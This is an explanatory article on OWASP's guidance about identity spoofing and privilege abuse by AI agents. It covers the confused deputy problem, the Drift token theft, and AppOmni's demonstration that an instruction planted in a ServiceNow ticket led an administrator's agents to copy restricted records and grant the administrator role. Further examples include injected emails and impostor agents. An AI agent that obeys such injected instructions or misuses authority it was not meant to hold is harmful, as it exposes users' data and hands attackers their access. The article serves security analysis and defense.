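# OWASP's guidance on identity spoofing and privilege abuse by AI agents (ASI03, T3 and T9)

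## The OWASP documents and their three entries on identity and privilege

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an online community, founded in 2001 and led by a non-profit foundation, that publishes free guidance on software security. Since February 2025, its Agentic Security Initiative has published guidance on AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling tools such as a mail system or a database.

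Two of the initiative's documents cover identity and privilege. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) is a taxonomy of threats, numbered T1 to T17 in version 1.1. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 (the Agentic Top 10), which OWASP (2025) released on 9 December 2025, has entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Three entries deal with who an agent acts as and what it may do: T3 (Privilege Compromise), T9 (Identity Spoofing and Impersonation) and ASI03 (Identity and Privilege Abuse).

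Most of the people who write these documents work for other organizations. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), credits hundreds of contributors and a review board with members from the US standards agency NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Cisco, among others. Keren Katz, who co-leads the list, manages AI security at the vendor Tenable, according to an OWASP press release (2025). OWASP is not a regulator, so neither document is binding, and the taxonomy opens with a notice that its contents are for general information. Companies adopt the guidance voluntarily, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues list Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon among those that refer to the initiative's guides in their own publications or products.

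### The basic terms, in one example

An employee in the sales office might ask an agent to look up last quarter's orders in a company database. Before the database returns anything, its software runs two checks. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization establishes what that party may do. For example, the party may be allowed to read the orders but not change them or open the payroll table.

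The employee would log in with a password, but the agent presents a token, which a program sends with its requests and a service accepts in place of a login. Passwords, keys, certificates and tokens are all credentials because each proves an identity to a system. Many tokens work for whoever holds them. A token's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. For example, "read the orders table" is a narrow scope, and "everything this employee can see" is a broad one.

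The company also has to decide whose authority the agent uses. Under delegation, the employee lets the agent act with some or all of her authority. If the agent runs inside her logged-in session, it has inherited permissions, meaning it can do everything she can, including things unrelated to last quarter's orders. The company can instead give the agent a non-human identity, which is an account or credential that belongs to software. OWASP warns that such accounts may lack the oversight that comes with a user's session, which raises the risk of misuse if nobody manages them carefully.

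Agents also read text from strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, which here could be a customer's comment stored with an order. The database can't detect this because it receives a well-formed request with a valid token, and both checks pass.

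### Privilege compromise (T3) and identity spoofing (T9)

OWASP defines T3 as a threat in which "attackers exploit weaknesses in permission management to perform unauthorized actions", often through misconfiguration or roles that an agent inherits as it runs. The fuller description also lists mismanaged roles and overly permissive configurations. Suppose an administrator temporarily gives the sales agent wider permissions to fix a fault and forgets to revoke them, and an attacker later gets the agent to access the payroll table. The attacker is using permissions the agent should no longer have, without faking its identity.

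T9 concerns false identity. Attackers "exploit authentication mechanisms to impersonate AI agents or users" and then act under that name. OWASP's fuller description also includes impersonating external services. T9 covers the theft or misuse of "a formal, persistent agent identity" too, for which OWASP's example is Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a scheme for giving agents accounts in a company's directory. Someone who steals such a credential can call the company's systems directly, without talking to the agent, so the agent's guardrails don't apply. In the sales office, somebody could copy the agent's token and query the database from another machine, even if the agent's permissions are set correctly.

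The words about stolen persistent identities were very probably added in version 1.1. The first version dates from February 2025, and Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID that May, so at least the Entra example must be later. Inconsistencies in the text also suggest revision. The summary table in 1.1 calls the threat "Identity Spoofing & Impersonation / Agent Identity Compromise", while the detailed entry keeps only the first half of that name. Elsewhere OWASP still writes that it has introduced no new threat for the supply chain, although T17 is now a separate supply chain threat.

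Sotiropoulos and colleagues call version 1.1 a minor update that aligns the taxonomy with the Agentic Top 10. If the inference is right, the change to T9 is more than minor. Flawless credential checks would stop an attacker who only pretends to be an agent, but not one who has stolen the agent's genuine credential.

### ASI03 and the attribution gap

ASI03 covers both identity spoofing (T9) and privilege abuse (T3). On a slide still marked "Release Candidate" in *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) traces the problem to poorly limited scopes and to delegation that happens while agents run. An attacker can then use credentials left in a cache, roles that an agent has inherited or scopes that someone delegated by accident, either to gain more privileges or to pose as another agent. His simpler description, "when an agent inherits more authority than it should have", covers only privilege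 abuse.

The entry also uses "identity" broadly. According to Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's guide, OWASP includes an agent's persona (who it claims to be), its keys, tokens and sessions, the permissions delegated to it, and the credentials for its tools. The persona matters because one agent may trust another based on a name or description. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, also from a vendor, describes an attacker who registers a fake persona such as "Admin Helper" and inherits the trust that goes with it, without stealing any credential.

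PointGuard AI lists four more patterns:

- A manager agent hands its full access to a worker agent with a narrow job.
- An agent caches credentials, and a later session misuses them.
- A low-privilege agent passes plausible instructions to a high-privilege one, which becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.
- A system checks authorization when a workflow starts, and the authorization no longer holds by the time the workflow ends.

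The last of these does not fit neatly under either T3 or T9. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) illustrates it with a trading agent. The system approves an order and queues it. The agent's trading limit then drops, but a worker process executes the order anyway because it treats the queued order as already approved. Nobody has faked an identity, and the role may have been correct at the time of the check. ASI03 therefore covers somewhat more than the two older entries combined.

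According to PointGuard AI's version of the entry, these problems stem from a mismatch between agents and identity systems designed for human users. An agent without a distinct, governed identity acts in an "attribution gap", which makes true least privilege (giving each party only the access its task requires) impossible. This explanation combines a claim about recording who acted with a claim about limiting access, and the evidence for them is uneven.

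*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent acts with a person's credential, every later log shows the action as if that person had taken it. More logging does not fix this, so the gap differs from T8, the taxonomy's entry on missing or opaque records. Adversa AI adds that a shared agent account ties actions to no one, while an inherited token ties them to the wrong person.

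The claim about limits holds only for an agent that runs in the employee's full session, where the database has no separate party to restrict. The company could instead issue a token in her name that covers only the orders table. The log would still show her name, but the agent's access would be narrow. A separate identity also doesn't limit an agent by itself, and an agent that has one can still hold far too much power. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) makes this point about existing identity standards, which establish who an agent is but not what it may do on each call.

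### Tool misuse and attacks on messages

OWASP distinguishes privilege compromise (T3) from tool misuse (T2 in the taxonomy, ASI02 in the Agentic Top 10) by whether the agent stayed within its granted permissions. Suppose a sales agent is allowed to read orders and send email, and an injected comment makes it email the orders to a stranger. This is tool misuse, because the agent had permission for each step. If the attacker had instead used a leftover administrator role to get the agent into payroll, it would be privilege compromise.

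To apply the test, one must first decide whose permissions count. If an agent's account can access payroll data, an employee without that access might persuade the agent to read it out. The agent would be acting within its own permissions but giving the employee data that hers don't cover. OWASP treats this as a privilege problem because the agent uses its authority for someone who lacks it. But OWASP's discussion of privilege also describes agents that chain permitted tools in unexpected ways, which is the distinguishing feature of T2.

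Secondary accounts further blur the line between tool misuse (ASI02) and identity abuse (ASI03). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives over-privilege as one cause of ASI02. Adversa AI gives the example of an agent that pulls up privileged legal correspondence while preparing for a customer meeting, and classes this as identity abuse even though the agent is authorized to read the correspondence. By OWASP's wording, this example belongs under tool misuse. A workable test for identity abuse is whether the agent or the requester used authority that nobody meant to give them.

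Attacks on messages between agents also have separate entries. T16 covers flaws in the protocols that agents use to reach tools and one another, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). ASI07 covers messages that an attacker can forge, alter or replay because the receiving agent does not verify the sender or the content. Both entries concern weaknesses in the channel, whereas ASI03 concerns the authority that an agent holds or passes on. In Sotiropoulos's example of ASI07, however, an attacker registers a fake peer agent with a copied description, which is hard to distinguish from the fake persona that PointGuard AI files under ASI03.

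These entries often overlap when applied to real incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) applies the Agentic Top 10 to 451 recorded failures and allows several codes for each. The records average 2.14 codes, and 350 have more than one. Its rule for ASI03 includes any abuse of delegation, credentials, authorization, identity or inherited privileges. An ASI03 count based on that rule therefore covers a very broad range of incidents, and adding it to the counts for neighboring entries would count many incidents twice.

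### Excessive Agency, the merger and the third place

OWASP's older Top 10 for language-model applications already covered some of these risks under the name Excessive Agency. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) summarizes the 2025 edition's root causes as excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. OWASP writes that Excessive Agency partially covers T3, and that agents raise the risk because they can delegate roles and call outside tools as they go. PointGuard AI calls ASI03 the agentic evolution of Excessive Agency. The taxonomy's description of T9 has no such cross-reference, which makes sense because stolen accounts were a problem long before language models.

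Excessive Agency is the condition that an attacker exploits in T3. A sales agent with access to payroll, for example, has excessive permissions even before anyone tries to misuse them. Excessive Agency rose from sixth in the 2025 list to third in the 2026 edition, so closely related risks now rank third in both of OWASP's lists.

OWASP has not settled on a single way to divide the subject. Its scoring project for AI vulnerabilities, AIVSS, separates access violation from impersonation, while ASI03 merges them. One practical reason to merge them is that a token carries both a name and a set of permissions, so a thief who copies it gets both, and an analyst gains little from deciding which came first. The taxonomy's own examples can be hard to sort. OWASP files a rogue agent that inherits legitimate credentials under T3 and a compromised HR agent whose existing permissions an attacker exploits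 under T9, but the two could easily be swapped.

Because of the merger, a security team can't tell from the label "ASI03" whether it needs to narrow an overly broad role or revoke a stolen credential. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the Agentic Top 10 and its language-model counterpart give too little detail on how attacks manifest and are difficult to turn into controls.

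*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) includes both raised privileges and forged identities in its working definition of ASI03, but its automated audit rule starts from a step in the agent's reasoning that contains an unverified escalation or skips a confirmation. The rule traces that step back to a forged context, a poisoned memory or an invalid delegation, and then forward to a high-privilege action outside the agent's expected scope. This would suit the case of the sales agent that an attacker talks into opening payroll. But a thief who uses a copied token on another machine leaves no reasoning step in the agent's record, so the rule would have no step to start from.

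OWASP has described in general terms how ASI03 came to be third. It cites peer review and more than 100 experts, while Sotiropoulos cites a large public consultation and evidence from real incidents combined with expert views. The launch announcement connects the entry with leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. None of these accounts gives a vote, a weighting or an incident count behind the order.

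Adversa AI gives its own reason for the ranking, which is that a hijacked agent can do only as much damage as its credentials allow. This is a good reason to take the entry seriously, but it would justify first place as easily as third. Without a published method, the ranking is best read as the contributors' collective judgment of importance, not an estimate of how often such abuse occurs.

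## Privilege compromise, inherited permissions and the confused deputy

Privilege compromise (T3) and much of ASI03 are essentially the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy tells a story he calls "nearly true" about an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

### Hardy's compiler and the capability remedy

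Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. To collect statistics on how people used the programming language, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

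Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to the system directory, but some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and the compiler would need changing whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

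Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It wrote statistics on its own authority and debugging output on the user's, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which authority to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files.

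Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would pass it a capability for the chosen file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one, and the file's name alone would not open it. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a modern equivalent in which the program that launches the compiler opens the debug file with its own limited permissions and passes the open file to the compiler.

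Hardy worked for Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built on capabilities, so he had a commercial interest in the remedy. He gives no measurements for his claims that capability systems were usually smaller and performed excellently, but his argument about the compiler doesn't depend on those claims.

### OWASP's version and the four conditions

In OWASP's version, the deputy is an AI agent that has higher privileges than its user, and someone tricks it into unauthorized actions on the user's behalf. The attack needs four conditions, and Tymshare's compiler met them all:

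1. The agent holds an authority. The compiler could write in the system directory.
2. The requester lacks it. The user had no right to write to the billing file.
3. The agent can't tell whose authority a request deserves. The compiler treated the billing file like any other destination.
4. The resource checks only the agent. The operating system looked at the compiler's permission and not at the user's.

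OWASP's example is an agent that queries a database without properly validating the user's input and credentials. Suppose the database holds 20,000 customer records, 2,000 for each of ten regions. An employee is allowed to read only region 3, but the agent serves the whole sales force, so its account can read all ten. She asks for every region's customers and gives a plausible reason. The agent sends the query under its own account, so the database checks that account's permissions and returns all 20,000 records, including 18,000 that she couldn't have opened herself.

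Removing any one condition stops the attack, but a partial fix may only reduce how much data is exposed. If the company limits the agent's account to regions 1 to 5, the employee still gets 8,000 records she shouldn't see, and colleagues in the other five regions can no longer use the agent. OWASP recommends narrowing the agent's permissions and also checking whether the user who submitted the prompt is authorized. If the database returns only what both the agent and the employee may read, she gets the 2,000 records for region 3, whatever she persuades the agent to request. This works only if her identity reaches the database in a form the agent can't change. If the agent fills in the name itself, she can try to persuade it to use her manager's.

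The third condition is the hardest to remove. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's idea of two masters to coding agents, which serve both the person who installed them and whatever outside file or tool description they last retrieved. An agent is in a worse position than the compiler, which produced statistics and debugging output as separate operations, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model takes in the user's request and the retrieved text together, and OWASP names this lack of separation between data and instructions as a weakness that attackers exploit.

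The deputy may also be the software between the agent and the database. *AI Identity* (2026) describes this risk in the Model Context Protocol, where tools share the privileges of the server that offers them. A seemingly harmless request can therefore lead a tool to perform a sensitive action with the server's authority. In the example, the company could limit the agent to region 3 and still lose the data for all ten regions if the tool server logs in to the database as an administrator.

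### How agents acquire too much authority

OWASP gives three scenarios for T3. In the first, an attacker persuades an agent to invoke temporary administrator rights, supposedly for troubleshooting, and then exploits a misconfiguration to keep them. The agent could raise its own privileges on a false pretext, and nothing removed them when the supposed troubleshooting ended. Removing them on time would still leave the attacker time to copy data.

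In the second scenario, an agent has access to several corporate systems, and an attacker uses it to get from HR to Finance because nothing properly enforces the agent's scope. Even if each system has sensible rules for its human users, a Finance system that checks only the agent's account can't detect that the request began with someone in HR who has no finance access.

In the third scenario, an attacker exploits weak access controls to create a rogue agent that inherits legitimate credentials. This is not a confused deputy attack, because the agent already does what the attacker wants and does not have to be tricked. The fault lies in the controls that let the attacker create the agent and give it those credentials.

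An agent inherits permissions when a developer or administrator has set up the software to pass them on, so OWASP's claim that agents, unlike traditional systems, "autonomously inherit permissions" is misleading. OWASP's example for office copilots is an ordinary misconfiguration that lets an attacker query the document store behind the agent and read files that should be off limits.

ASI03 adds cases in which authority passes between agents or outlasts its purpose. In the first pattern in PointGuard AI's summary, a manager agent passes its full access to a worker. Suppose the manager can read data for all ten regions and starts a worker to add up the orders for region 3. The worker can then read data for the other nine regions too, and an injected comment in a single order might make it do so.

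*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that a worker agent should receive only the tools, data and contacts that its task requires. A manager agent may invent tasks as it goes, so an administrator can't define every suitable role in advance, and the system has to work out the right permissions each time it starts a worker. People also grant too much access when they delegate to agents. Auth0, which sells login software, gives the example of a finance executive whose agent needs to check today's meetings but receives a token that also opens every email and document.

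Credentials kept in memory can give an agent broad access even when each one is narrow. Suppose that, to avoid giving the agent a broad account, the company has each employee supply a token for her own region. If the agent keeps the tokens after each session, then after serving one employee from each region it can read data from all ten regions, as it could with a broad account. An employee from region 7 could then ask about region 3, and the agent might answer using a colleague's token.

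Snyk's *Identity and privilege abuse*, a training lesson from a security vendor, describes an invented case that combines stored credentials with a relayed request. A data scientist has access to a weak agent that draws charts. He uses it to ask a powerful operations agent for a temporary cloud role to run a data pipeline. The operations agent trusts any message from an internal agent and still holds credentials from an earlier job, so it creates the role and sends back the credentials. He then points the pipeline at the HR database.

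According to Snyk, nothing checked whether the person behind the request was allowed to make it. Checking the charting agent's permissions would have been enough here, because that agent also had few privileges. It wouldn't have been enough if the request had passed through a highly privileged agent, since the last check would then have covered only that agent's permissions.

An agent can act on a permission that has lapsed since it was checked, as with the trading agent's queued order, without anyone tricking it. Capabilities alone don't prevent this, because a capability issued before the agent's limit dropped still works afterwards unless someone can revoke it.

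### An agent with exactly its user's permissions

OWASP's definition assumes that the agent has more privileges than its user. The case is harder when both have the same privileges. For example, an employee asks the agent to summarize her inbox, where an email from a stranger contains instructions to find a contract and send it to an outside address. The agent follows them. The employee is allowed to read the contract and to send email, so any check on her authorization passes, even though the stranger has gained the use of her authority.

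Taken literally, OWASP's wording doesn't cover this case, because the agent has no higher privileges than the employee. Its recommended check on "users submitting the prompts" doesn't help either, because the employee submitted the prompt and the mail system can't detect that a stranger wrote the instruction. OWASP's explanation of the cause does fit, since the agent failed to tell a legitimate request from an injected one. The definition would cover this case if it compared the agent's privileges with those of whoever wrote the instruction. The fourth condition needs a similar change, so that it applies even when the resource checks both the agent and its user, as long as the resource doesn't check the party whose instruction the agent is following.

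OWASP does describe such attacks, but outside its confused-deputy passage and under other names. In one of its copilot examples, classified as tool misuse (T2), an injected instruction makes the agent search a user's data and leak it through a calendar invitation. In another, classified as identity spoofing (T9), an injected instruction makes the agent corrupt customer records under the user's identity.

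Other definitions include different cases. The one in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) includes any agent that injected content manipulates into using legitimate authority for an attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The case of the stranger's email fits this definition. Under the rules in *The Agent Incident Registry*, it could count as both ASI02, because the agent stayed within its granted privileges, and ASI03, because the stranger abused privileges the agent had inherited. The audit rule in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* would not detect the attack if the agent's expected scope were everything the employee may do, but could detect it if the scope were only what a summary requires.

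That difference matters because a person's permissions are a poor guide to what a particular task requires. Help Net Security's *Your IAM was built for humans, AI agents don’t care* argues that a system that checks only the user's permissions can't determine how a request arose or whether it makes sense in context. The employee is allowed to send contracts to outsiders, but summarizing an inbox doesn't require it.

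Capabilities would help with part of this. The stranger's email can name the contract, but naming it doesn't give the agent the right to open it. If the employee's software gives the agent only a capability to read today's messages, the agent can't open the contract or send anything. But if she asks it to answer her messages, it also needs a capability to send email. A stranger could then get it to copy one correspondent's message into a reply to another, using only capabilities that she meant it to have.

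The programmers of Hardy's compiler decided which capability to use for each output, whereas an agent's model makes that choice while reading untrusted text. Capabilities therefore limit the authority an attacker can misuse, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

### ServiceNow's Now Assist agents

In 2025, the security company AppOmni demonstrated the same problem in ServiceNow's software, which companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. The software's Now Assist feature includes AI agents, and AppOmni found that someone with few privileges could plant instructions in a ticket and have an administrator's agents carry them out.

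According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025), an agent runs by default as a "dynamic user", with the roles of whoever invoked it. An administrator can instead assign it an "AI user", a dedicated account with fixed roles, regardless of who invokes the agent. Separate access lists determine who may invoke an agent, but they don't limit what it can reach afterwards.

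AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One read and categorized tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. To act as the attacker, he also created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. As that user, he wrote a ticket whose description included instructions for any agent reading it to fetch the contents of a restricted ticket, and to recruit other agents if necessary. When the administrator asked the first agent to process the ticket, the second copied the restricted text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

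ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address. The attacks worked only when the agents' tools ran without human approval, and they relied on a feature that lets agents find and call one another. By default, ServiceNow made newly published agents discoverable and put agents on the same channel into one team, often without users realizing it, according to AppOmni.

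The agents had only the administrator's permissions, so OWASP's literal definition of a confused deputy doesn't fit. The administrator was allowed to read the restricted ticket, and a check on her authorization would have passed. The ticket's author lacked authority, but the agents had no reason to treat the author as a requester. The attack that granted the administrator role does fit T3, since it left a user with privileges that nobody meant to give.

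Running the agents as AI users wouldn't necessarily have helped. ServiceNow notes that an agent with an elevated AI user will succeed even when a user with lower privileges invokes it. Organizations sometimes choose an elevated AI user for this reason, but it recreates OWASP's database case, in which the agent has more access than the employee. Role masking, which ServiceNow describes for its Australia release, narrows the roles available to an agent that runs as a dynamic user. It might have prevented the promotion to administrator, but an agent that handles tickets would probably still need to read them.

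According to ServiceNow's documentation for the Australia release, when a request is relayed, each component's access list is checked against the identity of the component directly before it. Under that rule, an employee allowed to invoke a powerful agent could use it to reach other agents that she couldn't invoke herself. The documentation for the earlier Yokohama release describes a check against the person who invoked the agent or workflow. It is unclear from the two pages whether the product changed or only the description.

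According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security team replied that the behavior was intended and clarified the documentation. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behavior under certain default settings. The AI Agent Index, a catalog of agent products hosted at MIT, classifies his work as risk research, not as an incident report. AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the finding. In a press release on 19 November, AppOmni (2025) announced a product that blocks such attacks on ServiceNow's agents.

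AppOmni's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about how common the problem is, which its tests don't measure. However, ServiceNow's own documentation confirms the central point that agents take on the invoking user's roles by default. Although that setting is fairly described as "intended", an administrator who asks an agent to categorize a ticket doesn't intend to give the ticket's author her access.

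## Identity spoofing, impersonation and stolen agent credentials

OWASP's entry on identity spoofing and impersonation (T9) covers impostor agents, stolen credentials, and attacks that take control of an agent running with a real user's roles. AppOmni's planted ticket, for example, took control of an administrator's ServiceNow agents without anyone forging an identity, because the agents really were running with the administrator's roles. The entry's six scenarios differ in what is false, and therefore in what could stop them. OWASP doesn't specify what the logs would contain, so the last column below is inferred from its descriptions.

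| OWASP's scenario | What is false | Does authentication work? | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rogue agent copies a trusted agent's behavior | The claim to be the trusted agent | No | The trusted agent |
| A malicious agent changes its identity to suit each platform | The identity it shows to each platform | No | Whichever identity it adopted |
| Injected text makes an email agent send malicious messages | The impression that the user wanted them sent | Yes | The user |
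| An attacker acts as another user to incriminate them | The claim to be that user | No | The other user |
| An attacker compromises an HR onboarding agent and creates accounts | The people behind the new accounts | Yes | The HR agent |
| An attacker finds an agent's long-lived token in cloud storage | The impression that the agent is making the requests | The token is genuine, but a thief holds it | The agent |

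### Impostor agents

In the scenario called behavioral mimicry, a rogue agent imitates a legitimate agent's interaction style and decisions until others trust it. This works only where people or agents judge identity by behavior. Suppose a sales agent accepts stock figures from a warehouse agent because the messages arrive in the usual format at the usual time. An impostor that learns the format can then send false figures without stealing credentials, but the imitation would fail if the sales agent asked for a certificate. OWASP gives a similar example for home security, where a malicious agent poses as a trusted assistant, sends false "all clear" signals and blocks real alerts.

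The agent that changes identity across platforms adapts to whatever proof of identity each platform accepts. OWASP adds in the same scenario that rogue agents on services such as GitHub can take over resources that weak policies unintentionally granted them. These agents don't need to impersonate anyone, so this problem fits privilege compromise (T3) better than identity spoofing (T9).

The creator of ASI03's fake "Admin Helper" invents a plausible role instead of copying an existing agent, so a rule against duplicate names wouldn't catch it. To detect it, other agents would need a list of the agents that the company has approved. An open directory, where agents look up others that can do a job, doesn't guarantee that the agents it lists are approved. SC Media, a security news outlet, reports that OWASP connects its guidance to cases from 2025 in which attackers inserted malicious agents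 into open directories to intercept sensitive data. A false listing works because other agents send their requests to the impostor.

Impersonation also appears under at least three other entries in the taxonomy. Under rogue agents (T13), a rogue agent poses as a financial approval agent to push through fraudulent transactions. Under human attacks on multi-agent systems (T14), an attacker compromises the agents that verify identities, so that one agent falsely vouches for another. OWASP also lists fake agent identities among the ways to corrupt an office copilot through its supply chain (T17). Counting only T9 cases would therefore miss impersonation classified under other entries.

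Even perfect identity checks don't guarantee good behavior. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes postmark-mcp, a package that connected agents to a tool. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding a line of code that sent data out. The package's name never changed, so anyone who checked only the name would have accepted the malicious version.

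### Real agents acting in a user's name

In OWASP's email scenario, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads, and the agent sends malicious messages on behalf of a legitimate user. The same technique corrupts customer records in OWASP's copilot example. The mail system and the customer database both identify the account correctly and accept a request that the account is allowed to make.

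Both examples fit tool misuse (T2) and the wider sense of the confused deputy, but neither involves the weak authentication in OWASP's definition of T9. T9 adds the consequence that the actions are "directly attributed to the user's identity". A company that responded to the label "identity spoofing" by strengthening its logins would not prevent either attack.

The scenario about incriminating another user is different because the attacker exploits weak authentication. OWASP doesn't mention an agent acting in it, and the same attack could happen in any system with poor login checks. However, an attacker could get a similar result by planting instructions where a colleague's agent will read them. The false evidence would then be more convincing than after a break-in, because there would be no suspicious login.

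Suppose the company discovers that an employee's account has emailed a customer list to an outside address. The mail log shows her account, a valid session and her usual computer, and all of it is accurate. To establish that she is innocent, an investigator needs to know three more things:

- whether she or the agent sent the message
- what she had asked the agent to do
- what the agent had read before it acted.

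The attribution gap concerns only the first of these. If the agent had its own identity, the log would show that the agent sent the message, but not whether the employee or a stranger had told it to. Without a record of who instructed the agent, an employee who deliberately had it send the list could blame an injected instruction, and the company couldn't easily disprove it.

OWASP's copilot example for repudiation and untraceability (T8) also starts with an email containing injected instructions, but it focuses on the lack of a log of what the agent did. A single attack can therefore count as T2 because the agent had permission, T8 because nobody can reconstruct it, and T9 because the wrong person appears responsible. In another T8 example, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a logging agent remove fraudulent transactions from the log. The records needed to clear an employee should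 therefore be stored where the agent can't alter them.

### Taking over an agent's identity

In OWASP's example, an HR onboarding agent has a genuine identity and legitimate permission to create accounts. An attacker who compromises the agent can create fraudulent accounts that look like part of its normal work. These accounts can pass later login checks, and repairing the agent doesn't remove them. OWASP's rogue agents category (T13) includes a very similar case in which a compromised HR agent grants fraudulent salary increases.

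In the scenario OWASP calls persistent agent identity takeover, an attacker extracts the long-lived token of a company's AI agent from misconfigured cloud storage. The attacker then uses the token across several of the company's services and gains further privileges, without needing any contact with the agent. Because those services trust the agent's identity, the attacker remains undetected until someone revokes or replaces the token.

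The thief avoids the agent's guardrails because they come before the point where the token is needed. In the sales office, an ordinary request might go through four steps:

1. A filter checks the employee's message for signs of an attack.
2. The model reads the message along with its standing instructions, which might include a rule never to export more than 50 customer records.
3. The agent's software asks a person to approve anything sensitive.
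4. The software sends a query to the database with the agent's token.

A thief who has the token starts at step 4. If the token permits access to all 20,000 customer records, the thief can retrieve them all, because the 50-record rule existed only in the model's instructions. There is also no model to refuse a suspicious request and no conversation to review afterwards.

The database's own restrictions still apply to someone using a stolen token. If the token covers only region 3, the thief can reach only region 3, and a 50-record limit that the database enforces also applies to the thief. Companies are most exposed when they give an agent broad access and rely on its instructions to limit what it does.

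### The theft of Drift's tokens

A theft in August 2025 closely resembled the cloud storage scenario. It involved Drift, a chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support cases. Adversa AI has reconstructed the attack and uses it as its main example of ASI03.

Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code, and set up unauthorized guest accounts and workflows there. They later moved into Drift's AWS environment, which stored the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. Adversa AI dates the token theft to the spring in its timeline but to August in its step-by-step account.

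The stolen credentials included refresh tokens, which an application uses to obtain new access tokens without another login. The attackers could use them to connect to a customer's Salesforce data as the Drift application. They never faced multi-factor authentication, because it protects logins and they didn't need to log in. Adversa AI describes it as "bypassed" in one place and not bypassed in another.

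From 8 to 18 August, the attackers exported support cases, accounts, user details and sales opportunities from more than 700 organizations, a figure Adversa AI attributes to Google's threat intelligence group. The victims included Google itself and the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Tenable. Adversa AI says the queries looked like legitimate chatbot activity, and that Drift could export entire databases because its scopes were too broad.

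On 20 August, a mass revocation of tokens disabled every connection between Drift and Salesforce. Google published an advisory six days later, and in September an investigation by the security firm Mandiant confirmed that the attackers had first got in through GitHub.

Revoking Drift's tokens ended the attackers' access, but it came two days after the main period of theft and couldn't recover the copied data. The attackers had searched that data for other credentials, including cloud access keys and passwords that people had pasted into support tickets. The revocation didn't affect those credentials, so the affected companies had to find and replace them separately. Adversa AI lists the number of secondary breaches as unknown.

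The Drift attack was ordinary credential theft from a chatbot supplier. The attackers never deceived a model, and the attack would have worked the same way if Drift had been a simple web form that copied inquiries into Salesforce and held the same tokens.

Guidance on agents can still reasonably include it, because it fits ASI03's broad definition of identity and shows that a thief can use an AI product's access without interacting with the AI. It fits T9's phrase "formal, persistent agent identity" less well, because the tokens belonged to an application's connections, not to an agent's own account in a company directory.

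Stolen credentials could do more damage if the agent has accumulated access to many kinds of system. Adversa AI gives an invented example of an agent that starts with access to email so that it can summarize support tickets. Over six months, its owners add customer records, chat, a database, cloud storage and the company's deployment pipeline without reviewing its access. The Drift breach reached many companies because one supplier held tokens for hundreds of customers, so it isn't evidence of this danger.

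Adversa AI also cites an estimate by the security company CyberArk that the average enterprise has 82 machine identities for every human one. This count includes API keys and service accounts of every kind, so it indicates the size of a problem that predates AI agents, not how much agents contribute to it.

### ASI03 in OWASP's incident reports

OWASP has published roundups of AI security incidents since early 2025. OWASP (2025) noted that its second-quarter edition included "both documented exploits and research efforts", so the number of entries does not equal the number of victims. The 2026 editions use the Agentic Top 10's codes, but OWASP's summaries of those editions give no total for ASI03, so any count based on the published descriptions is an estimate.

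The first roundup of the year, which OWASP (2026) published on 14 April, covers the period from 1 January to 11 April. Claw Times, a news site, lists its eight cases. They can be sorted by whether an attacker harmed anyone:

| Kind of case | Cases | Possible ASI03 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Mexican government agencies; Mercor and LiteLLM; Flowise; Claude Code malware lures | Mercor and LiteLLM |
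| Failures with no reported attacker | OpenClaw inbox deletion; Meta data leak | Meta data leak |
| Weaknesses with no reported victim | Google's Vertex AI; GrafanaGhost | Google's Vertex AI |

By this reading, three of the eight could belong under ASI03, and only one of those three was an attack on victims. OWASP may classify them differently. It gave the breach of the Mexican agencies, which exposed about 150 GB of tax and voter data, the agentic code for tool misuse (ASI02).

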